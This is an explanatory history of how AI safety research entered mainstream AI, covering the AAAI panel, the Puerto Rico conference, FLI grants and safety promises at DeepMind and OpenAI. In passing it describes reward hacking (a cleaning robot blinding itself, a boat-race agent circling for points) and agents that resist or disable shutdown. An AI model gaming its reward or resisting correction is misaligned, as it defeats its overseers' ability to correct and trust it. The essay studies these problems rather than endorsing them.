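The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, but none from MIRI or FHI.

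In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported that panellists were sceptical overall that computers would design ever more intelligent computers in an "intelligence explosion", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer problems.

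The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman thought the two meetings were only partly comparable. The biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough and had recently halted some experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

The panel rejected MIRI's and FHI's main reason for doing safety research, but its members agreed that more work on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. Other subgroups recommended research on machines that explain their reasoning, on smooth transitions between automation and human control, and on the criminal use of AI. Much of this work would later count as AI safety.

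### A bestseller

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* began as a chapter of another book. According to Sandberg, Bostrom started writing about threats to human survival in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew too long. It came out as a separate book in 2014 and became a bestseller.

Its arguments were mostly the ones he and Omohundro had already made, but the examples were easy to remember. In the best known, a superintelligent machine is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Asking for only a million paperclips doesn't solve the problem, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly and might convert the planet into equipment for recounting them.

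Burden et al. report praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and think the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding. Musk tweeted that August that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Publicity did not persuade the people who built AI systems. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, recalls in "The Scouts", a 2025 episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*, that some researchers felt threatened by the warnings and feared for their funding. The two sides rarely talked, and each thought the other crazy, reckless or unscrupulous.

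### Three days in Puerto Rico

FLI responded by bringing both sides together for a conference at a hotel in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark says that in his invitation he put a picture of a man digging his car out of the snow beside one of the hotel's beach, and asked recipients which they would prefer in January.

The organisers gave AI researchers a large part in running the Puerto Rico conference. The scientific committee listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) had eleven members, including all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier; Google's director of research, Peter Norvig; and both chairs of the AAAI panel. Nobody from MIRI or FHI sat on it, although the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists itself as an organiser and as author of the technical agenda. The money and organisational support came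 from FLI, CSER and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also gave to MIRI and FHI.

The critics came as guests. Bostrom spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" alongside Musk, Tallinn and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz. Yudkowsky sat on the discussion panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Other sessions covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI, so a researcher could attend without endorsing any claim about superintelligence. The organisers kept journalists out, barred participants from repeating others' remarks without permission, and left two hours free each afternoon for people to talk on the beach.

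Bostrom gives a practical reason for wanting builders involved. If researchers had united in denying any risk, he says, safety ideas would have stayed with people who could not put them into practice. He assumed that only developers could implement a solution, which comes close to conceding half of the argument that outsiders should build AI themselves. But he did not think outsiders had to become developers to reach the people who were.

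Tegmark remembers people who had thought each other crazy changing their minds over lunch, but he organised the meeting and is not a neutral witness. The guest list is more reliable evidence of what the meeting achieved. The group photograph includes at least five of the AAAI panellists, as well as Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, who published a joint paper on interruptible agents the following year. But their connection may predate the meeting, since Orseau had won a prize at a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence held in Oxford alongside FHI's own conference.

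In the slides for his talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman names Google, Facebook and Baidu as companies with strong commercial interests in AI. Google and DeepMind were prominent in San Juan, but Facebook and Baidu had no one on the committee or the programme.

### The letter and its research priorities

The meeting led to an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 signatories on 11 January, including DeepMind's founders, Horvitz, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Future of Life Institute later put the total at over 8,000. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, so support extended to a developer whose leaders did not particularly fear superintelligence.

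Signing the letter required no major commitment. It mentioned neither human extinction nor superintelligence, and it asked for research rather than restraint. Selman's slides suggest a reason for this approach. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which were already in use. He thought an agreement to add safeguards to AI systems was more promising.

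The outsiders' ideas appear in the longer document that went with the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide the technical work into four parts:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets them does not also do something unwanted. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to collect as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.
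- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running.

Russell and colleagues go through the list twice, first for systems such as driverless cars and then for AI that might exceed human performance at most mental tasks. MIRI's and FHI's problems appear in the second pass. Verification includes the difficulty, derived from Gödel's work, that a self-modifying system has in verifying its successors. Validity covers decision theory, uncertainty about logic and the problem of specifying human values. Control covers Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments about self-preservation and resources, followed by corrigibility. Russell and colleagues thought theoretical and practical work on corrigibility looked "tractable and useful".

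This arrangement made MIRI's topics look like extensions of ordinary engineering. A researcher who already worked on proving software correct could see how a less familiar problem followed from a familiar one. It helped that Stuart Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook. Daniel Dewey, his co-author on the paper, worked at FHI.

Russell and colleagues also lowered the burden of proof by arguing that superhuman AI did not have to be likely to justify a modest amount of research, as long as its probability was not negligible. They pointed out that people insure their homes without expecting them to burn down, and that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The argument is sound, but it gives no reason to stop a project, and they left out MIRI's view that a developer who cannot make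 a system corrigible should abandon it.

Russell and colleagues presented their agenda as a "natural continuation" of efforts such as the AAAI panel, but the way they quoted the panel's report made the continuity look smoother than it was. They reproduced its scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research. They used an ellipsis to omit its scepticism about large-scale loss of control, which was the danger they were discussing in that part of their document. They also left out the panel's advice to reassure the public.

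### Musk's money

At the end of the Puerto Rico meeting, Musk promised $10 million for safety research, which the Future of Life Institute used to run a grants competition. The institute received about 300 applications asking for roughly $100 million in total, and invited about a quarter of the applicants to submit full proposals. On 1 July 2015, Tegmark announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over three years (*And the winners are…*, 2015).

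Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million, and FLI held back his remaining $4 million for whichever areas came to look most promising. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). It considered this the first grants programme explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

The largest award went to a joint centre of FHI and CSER for research on AI policy. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) puts it at $1.5 million, while the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) puts it at £1 million. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in all, about a quarter of the total. MIRI won money for research on aligning superintelligent systems, and Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each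 led a project on how machines could learn what people value.

Other winners had no such history with the subject. Thomas Dietterich received a grant for systems that recognise unfamiliar situations, and Manuela Veloso received one for systems that explain their decisions. Both had sat on the AAAI panel, and their topics were close to what it had recommended in 2009, so the grants may have changed how their research was described more than what it covered. Other grants funded projects on the economic effects of AI and on keeping weapons under human control.

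The field was small enough for the donors, judges and applicants to know one another. Dewey helped administer the competition while his colleagues at FHI applied. Two of Open Philanthropy's staff shared a house with MIRI's executive director. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. Its representatives attended the final review meeting, and it judged that the panel had favoured neither academics nor the existing safety groups.

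Open Philanthropy also criticized reviewers for advising finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, after which some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. It thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. The first large sum for AI safety therefore funded little research on deep learning, the technique that was transforming AI. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser, was among those who reviewed the applications for Open Philanthropy.

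### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei helped fill that gap in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Amodei, Olah and Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's main deep-learning group at the time, and Schulman at OpenAI, which was six months old. Steinhardt was a graduate student at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. Both students had been in Puerto Rico.

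Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of a machine-learning system. They sorted the causes by where the designer goes wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, which creates the problem of oversight. Even with a sound objective, the system may do harm while it learns or when its surroundings change. They illustrated all five problems with an office cleaning robot.

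| Problem | What the robot might do | Related idea among the outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Omohundro's and Bostrom's agents, which disregard whatever their goals leave out |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess | Bostrom's agents that take control of their own reward signal |
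| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone with the sweet wrappers, because it cannot ask about every object | MIRI's question of how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | No close counterpart |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Use methods in an office that are safe only on a factory floor | Soares and Fallenstein's warning that good behaviour in tests may not carry over |

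"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed approaches to each problem and experiments that researchers could try on existing systems. To limit side effects, for example, a designer could penalise a cleaning robot for changing its environment. It is difficult to define "change" so that the robot isn't penalised for changes that would have happened anyway, which would give it a reason to prevent them.

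"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited Bostrom, MIRI and the open letter, but distanced itself from the most dramatic claims. It argued that accidents could be discussed usefully without invoking a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, and that invoking one could make the discussion needlessly speculative. This made the subject easier for other researchers to accept, but it also changed what they were accepting. A robot that knocks over a vase, one of the paper's examples, is a nuisance that a company has every commercial reason to fix. The paper's five problems do not include corrigibility, the topic on which MIRI had placed its most demanding norm.

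"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six contributors, four of whom worked for frontier developers. Their familiarity with deep learning probably explains why machine-learning researchers found the paper more usable than MIRI's agenda. That supports Anthropic's view that safety researchers should work close to the systems. Yet the paper contained no new experiments and required no access to a large model. Its writers had a fluency in machine learning that MIRI lacked, and a person can acquire that fluency without building a frontier system.

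### People and money

Both DeepMind and OpenAI soon had small groups working on these questions. Amodei moved to OpenAI in mid-2016 to lead its safety research, and Christiano joined him early in 2017. By the end of 2016 DeepMind's group included Jan Leike, who had come from FHI, and Viktoriya Krakovna, who had co-founded FLI and helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting while a doctoral student at Harvard.

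The two groups' first major joint project, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), addressed the problem of oversight. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify by hand, from about 900 comparisons that took the person less than an hour. Developers later used the same method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT to follow instructions. This kind of safety research therefore paid for itself, so a company's support for it is weak evidence that the company would accept a loss for the sake of safety.

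DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) was closer to the outsiders' original worries. It presented simple computer games in which an agent could earn a high visible score by behaving unsafely, for instance by disabling an off switch. A graduate student could now test corrigibility on a laptop. The researchers tried two standard learning algorithms, and neither solved the games satisfactorily.

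Spending on the whole field is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as safety. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, made an early estimate of under $2 million in 2014 and $6–7 million in 2016. If he was roughly right, the FLI grants, at a little over $2 million a year, were about as large as the entire field's annual spending before them.

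Sandberg's figures for FHI show the same growth at a single institute. Its main funder provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than £200,000 a year. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI had three salaried researchers in its first years and about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. These figures overstate the growth of AI safety, because FHI also worked on biological risks and moral philosophy, and Oxford's limits on hiring left much of the 2018 grant unspent. But its largest team worked on AI governance, and FHI's members had started to publish regularly at AI conferences to answer practitioners who doubted that there was any science in AI safety.

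### What AI researchers told surveys

The best evidence on opinion comes from surveys of people who had published at leading conferences. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran three. It received $49,310 from FLI's grants competition and a smaller sum from FHI, which together were enough to pay a part-time researcher until September 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the first survey as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, several of them at FHI, asked a similar question in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

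The question was how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Respondents could choose from five answers, from "much less" to "much more".

| Survey year | Whom the researchers invited | Responses | Response rate | Share answering "more" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% | 48% |
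| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

At least 79% of those invited to each survey did not reply, and people who care about the future of AI may have been more willing to answer. This bias could inflate every figure in the last column, but it explains the rise only if the bias grew. Respondents were also answering relative to current priorities. Safety research expanded a good deal after 2016, so someone who wanted the same total amount throughout would have become less likely to answer "more". Opinion may therefore have shifted more than the figures show.

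AI Impacts also defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. This included work on making models easier to understand. A researcher could therefore want more safety research even if they thought Bostrom's scenarios were absurd.

Another question in the 2016 survey was closer to the outsiders' concern. Respondents read an argument by Russell that a highly capable system will pursue exactly the goal it has, with possibly disastrous results if its designers left something out. About 70% thought this pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only about 8% thought it more valuable to work on it at that time than on other problems in AI.

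A poll by Oren Etzioni, another member of the AAAI panel, shows how much scepticism remained. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), he reported asking 193 Fellows of the AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni took this as a refutation of Bostrom, but he had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and a researcher who expects it in 40 years can still want people to prepare for it.

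### Deep learning as the rival explanation

AI suddenly got much better during this period, which may explain the change without any influence from the outsiders. Selman's account is the best evidence for this view, because he had chaired the sceptical panel and then watched his colleagues' mood change. He recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist, but that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed this mainly to machine perception, which had finally started to work after more than 50 years, so that engineers could connect their existing methods for planning and reasoning to systems that see and hear. He also cited the success of deep learning, which few had predicted, and commercial investment on a new scale. He did not list Bostrom's book or anything else the outsiders had done among the causes.

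Some safety research clearly grew out of deep learning alone. At the end of 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, several of them at Google, showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that tiny changes to a picture could make a network misidentify it. Their discovery started a large literature on robustness and owed nothing to MIRI. Anyone who trained enough systems would also have run into reward hacking. In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players even though it caught fire and never finished the course.

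Deep learning explains the choice of problems less well. An engineer whose boat goes in circles has a reason to study badly designed rewards, but no system in 2015 gave anyone a reason to ask whether a machine would resist being switched off. That question entered the research priorities from Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI. DeepMind's researchers were testing for such resistance two years later, long before any product showed it.

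The timing of the funding is also evidence of the outsiders' influence. Companies had been spending heavily on deep learning since at least 2013, but the first grants programme for academic safety research was funded by a donor who had publicly recommended Bostrom's book, through FLI, a charity founded to campaign on such risks. The 300 applications can support either side, because they show that many researchers were ready to do this work before FLI offered to fund it, but also that nobody else had offered to.

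The surveys also suggest that progress in AI was not enough to change researchers' minds. Support for safety research rose only from 69% to 70% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most of the increase came between 2016 and 2019, when safety papers, grants and research groups were new and the best-known successes of deep learning were in games and image recognition. This evidence is at most suggestive, because the 2023 survey drew on a wider group and the question's wording makes it difficult for support to rise once it is already high.

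Deep learning probably made researchers willing to listen, and the outsiders already had ideas to offer them. Without the outsiders, work on robustness and faulty rewards would probably have begun at about the same time, but work on shutdown and the control of superhuman systems would probably have begun some years later. The outsiders did influence what researchers studied, but that influence had not yet put any conditions on what the companies could build or sell.

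## Safety conditions at the founding and sale of DeepMind and OpenAI

Some people who worried about AI tried to bargain for binding safety conditions. A young laboratory needs money, and later it may need a buyer or a reputation for responsibility. Anyone who can supply these can ask for a safety promise in return, such as a contract clause or a board seat.

The laboratory needs the money when it makes the promise, but the promise matters years later, when the technology may be worth a great deal and the laboratory no longer needs the person it made the promise to. The promise is likely to last only if someone other than the laboratory's managers still has the power to enforce it.

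### DeepMind's first investors

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, knew Yudkowsky's ideas well before the company existed. In 2006 he argued on his blog that nobody could prove in advance that a powerful AI would be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. His 2008 doctoral thesis ended with a warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. MIRI's Canadian arm gave him a $10,000 prize for his research. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, he called AI the greatest risk of the century, with engineered pathogens a close second.

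Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at MIRI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in San Francisco in August 2010. They were looking for someone to fund years of research with no product in sight. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of MIRI's main donors. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation by *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843*.

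Thiel invested in DeepMind after an introduction from MIRI, but he did not share MIRI's fears. At the previous year's summit, 1843 reports, he had said he was less worried about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Nothing in the published accounts suggests he asked DeepMind for any promise about safety.

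Other investors did have safety in mind. Jaan Tallinn, who also donated to MIRI and FHI, bought shares in DeepMind. So did Elon Musk, who said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make a profit. Minority shareholders can ask questions and get answers, but they usually cannot stop a project. Hassabis also kept in touch with FHI, where he gave a talk a few months after the summit, but FHI had no formal say in the company.

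### The terms of the sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to the magazine 1843, and the early investors made a return of about 5,000%. The sale also ended their role as shareholders, so anyone who had invested to watch over the company lost that position when it became much more powerful.

DeepMind's founders were in a good position to ask for conditions because Facebook had also been interested in buying the company. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance.

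The most detailed description of the board comes from a 2019 article in the magazine 1843 about an unpublished contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The contract gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI means a system about as capable as people in most kinds of intellectual work. The three founders sat on the board, and Google never published a list of the other members.

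If this account is right, DeepMind's founders got more on paper than anyone else obtained from a frontier developer in these years, because the agreement concerned who would control the technology itself. But the board's main power would begin only when AGI existed, and somebody would first have to decide that a system counted as AGI. Until then, the board had no obvious say over the systems DeepMind was building. The founders were Google employees by then, and no outside body was a known party to the contract, so it is hard to see who could have sued if Google had ignored it.

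The evidence for all this is thin. Hassabis refused to speak to *1843*, whose 25 sources mostly stayed anonymous. He did talk with Sebastian Mallaby for more than thirty hours for Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. But Hassabis has an interest in how people remember the negotiations, so his recollections cannot fully settle what Google agreed to.

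### One meeting at SpaceX

Only one meeting of an oversight board with outside members is publicly known. Musk hosted it in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, his rocket company, and the investor Reid Hoffman, DeepMind's founders and senior Google executives, including Larry Page, attended. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, warned at the meeting of public anger if AI destroyed jobs, and that Page was more relaxed about it. No decisions from the meeting are publicly known.

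By December Musk had helped to found OpenAI, which competed with DeepMind for researchers. That made him a bad choice to oversee DeepMind, and the group did not meet again. It is unclear whether the group was the board described in the contract or an early version of it. Either way, DeepMind had chosen an overseer with enough money and knowledge of AI to start his own laboratory.

### DeepMind's later attempts at independence

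DeepMind and Google tried several other arrangements over the next six years.

| Arrangement | What it could decide | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers of DeepMind Health, 2016–2018 | They could investigate the health division and publish what they found, but could not stop a project | They issued two annual reports, and the panel ended when Google took over the division |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society, from 2017 | It chose topics for research on the effects of AI, with advice from outside fellows including Bostrom | It funded and published research |
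| A separate legal structure for DeepMind, under discussion until 2021 | It would have put powerful AI outside Google's sole control | Google ended the talks |
| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | Google executives could review sensitive projects, including DeepMind's | It left the final say with Google |

The health reviewers left the fullest public record. DeepMind had built an app for the Royal Free hospital group in London, using the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2017 the British data regulator ruled that the hospital group had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records. The reviewers also criticised the arrangement, and in their second report they asked DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with Google more clearly. Five months later, Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind's health division. The reviewers had been free to criticise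 DeepMind publicly, but they could not prevent the reorganisation, which ended their role.

The talks about a separate legal structure were far more ambitious. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had wanted the kind of legal form that charities use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. They had little bargaining power, since DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019 and depended on Google to cover such losses and supply its computers. In 2014 the founders could have sold to another buyer or stayed independent, but they no longer had either option.

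The ban on military use has not survived. In February 2025, Google dropped its own public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post defending the change. A 2026 blog post, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, reports that Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a researcher who tried to prevent the agreement, resigned. The 2026 post argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen.

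Google may not have breached the contract, since nobody has published its wording. Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and a 2014 promise about DeepMind's technology might not cover the merged lab's models. But the condition did not achieve its purpose. It reached the third stage, a developer's own commitment, but did not hold once keeping it would have meant losing government business.

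### OpenAI's plan for a veto on dangerous releases

The people who founded OpenAI did not trust Google to develop AGI alone. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. In June he suggested that five people, including Musk and himself, should decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious. These emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

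Altman made a more specific proposal on 20 November. He, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would form the new non-profit's board and then elect two outsiders to join them. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

Altman's proposal was more practical than DeepMind's agreement because it applied whenever OpenAI wanted to release something dangerous, even if nobody had declared that AGI had arrived. The two outsiders might also have given the board some independence. But the proposal did not say who would decide whether a system was dangerous enough to need the board's consent. If the managers decided, they could avoid a veto by judging that the system was not dangerous enough.

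In his reply, Musk objected to Y Combinator's role and to the plan to pay researchers partly in its stock, but he did not discuss the safety rule. It is unclear whether the rule reached the bylaws. In the statement of purpose in its certificate of incorporation, from that December, OpenAI promised technology that benefits the public and open-source releases "when applicable", but did not include the rule.

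A later episode shows how little a board can do if managers choose what to tell it. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, has said that the directors learned of the release from Twitter. ChatGPT posed little threat to the safety of humanity, so the 2015 rule might not have applied to it, but the directors had no chance to judge that before the release.

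### A board seat for $30 million

Open Philanthropy gained a formal role at OpenAI in 2017. It recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave this partnership as its reason for the grant, although it also thought the money would probably do some good by itself.

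OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support together with a larger role for itself. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He also hoped to bring OpenAI into closer contact with groups such as FHI. These aims were not conditions that OpenAI could break, and Open Philanthropy did not list any kind of system that OpenAI must not build or release, or any event that would stop the payments.

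One disagreement between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy was about openness. OpenAI at first emphasised distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought some major advances might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By the time of the grant, OpenAI had published material closer to this view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. The grant can't have caused OpenAI's change of position, because the change came first.

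Open Philanthropy's reasoning supports part of the argument for building AI. It thought if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations working only on reducing risk. Its grant to OpenAI was eight times as large as the one it gave MIRI later that year. A major funder of the outsiders had thus concluded that the best way to influence frontier AI was through a company that built it.

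Personal ties make Open Philanthropy's judgement harder to assess. It disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships probably gave Karnofsky a better understanding of the laboratory, but they also meant that some of the funder's advisers had a stake in the grant. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021.

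Soon after the announcement, Ben Hoffman (2017) criticised the arrangement in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was not important to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else in return for the seat, namely the public support of a funder known for its concern about AI risk.

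OpenAI later stated that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which would make the grant roughly a fifth of its early donations. Even so, Hoffman was probably right that Open Philanthropy had little bargaining power, because OpenAI could have refused any condition it disliked and carried on without the grant. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter recalls Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with "no worries if not".

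A seat on the board still carried some power. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors, with Greg Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. A commenter in the same forum discussion wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, but added that it is hard to show what any single director has changed. No public record shows Karnofsky blocking a release or a funding deal.

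The board's most important attempt to use its power came after he left. Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Altman returned within five days. Toner then left the board. The directors had the formal power to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and Microsoft's support.

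### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, while Karnofsky was on the board. It contained the most demanding promise that either company made in public. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety, a danger that researchers at FHI had already modelled mathematically.

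OpenAI made the unusual promise to help a competing project win if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and had an even chance of success. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project met these conditions. Outsiders could point to the promise but had no way to enforce it.

The promise also works best when it is least needed. If one careful laboratory has a clear lead, the others can see whom they should help. When several are close together, each can think itself the leader, or the most careful, and conclude that the others should stop. They also have the strongest reasons to cut corners when the race is close.

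OpenAI's Charter comes closer than anything Anthropic has published to claiming that outsiders cannot set norms. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". An organisation that believes this has a reason to keep up with its rivals, and therefore a reason to conclude that the conditions for standing aside have not been met.

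OpenAI continued to cite the promise for several years. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise and the cap on investors' profits as evidence that OpenAI's structure encouraged good behaviour. The cap was meant to reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for unlimited profit.

A possible test of OpenAI's Charter came in March 2025, when Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI safety researchers, told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Taken literally, the forecast fell within two years. OpenAI carried on competing. It could reasonably have doubted the forecast or thought itself just as close, and Anthropic had not defined powerful AI in the way the Charter defined AGI. A laboratory can easily use such reasons to avoid the trigger without openly breaking its word.

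OpenAI came closest to joining forces with another laboratory during the crisis of November 2023. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic just after they dismissed Altman, and that he was unhappy with the idea. The directors were trying to resolve an emergency, and his account does not suggest that they thought the Charter required a merger.

It is now unclear whether OpenAI's promise still holds. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat it. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Pausing to solve a shared problem would be a much smaller concession than helping a rival to finish first. Altman also promises to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, concludes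 that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But OpenAI left the Charter on its website after publishing the new principles, so it has not formally withdrawn the promise.

### What the trial decided

In 2024 Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman over OpenAI's early promises, arguing that they had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund by turning it into a profit-making business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that if he had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

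OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. This defence matters for any donor who hopes to influence a laboratory, because emails about a shared mission can show what the founders discussed but may not create a legal duty.

The court never ruled on that argument, because on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that the only open question was "WHEN they did it" and reports that he planned to appeal.

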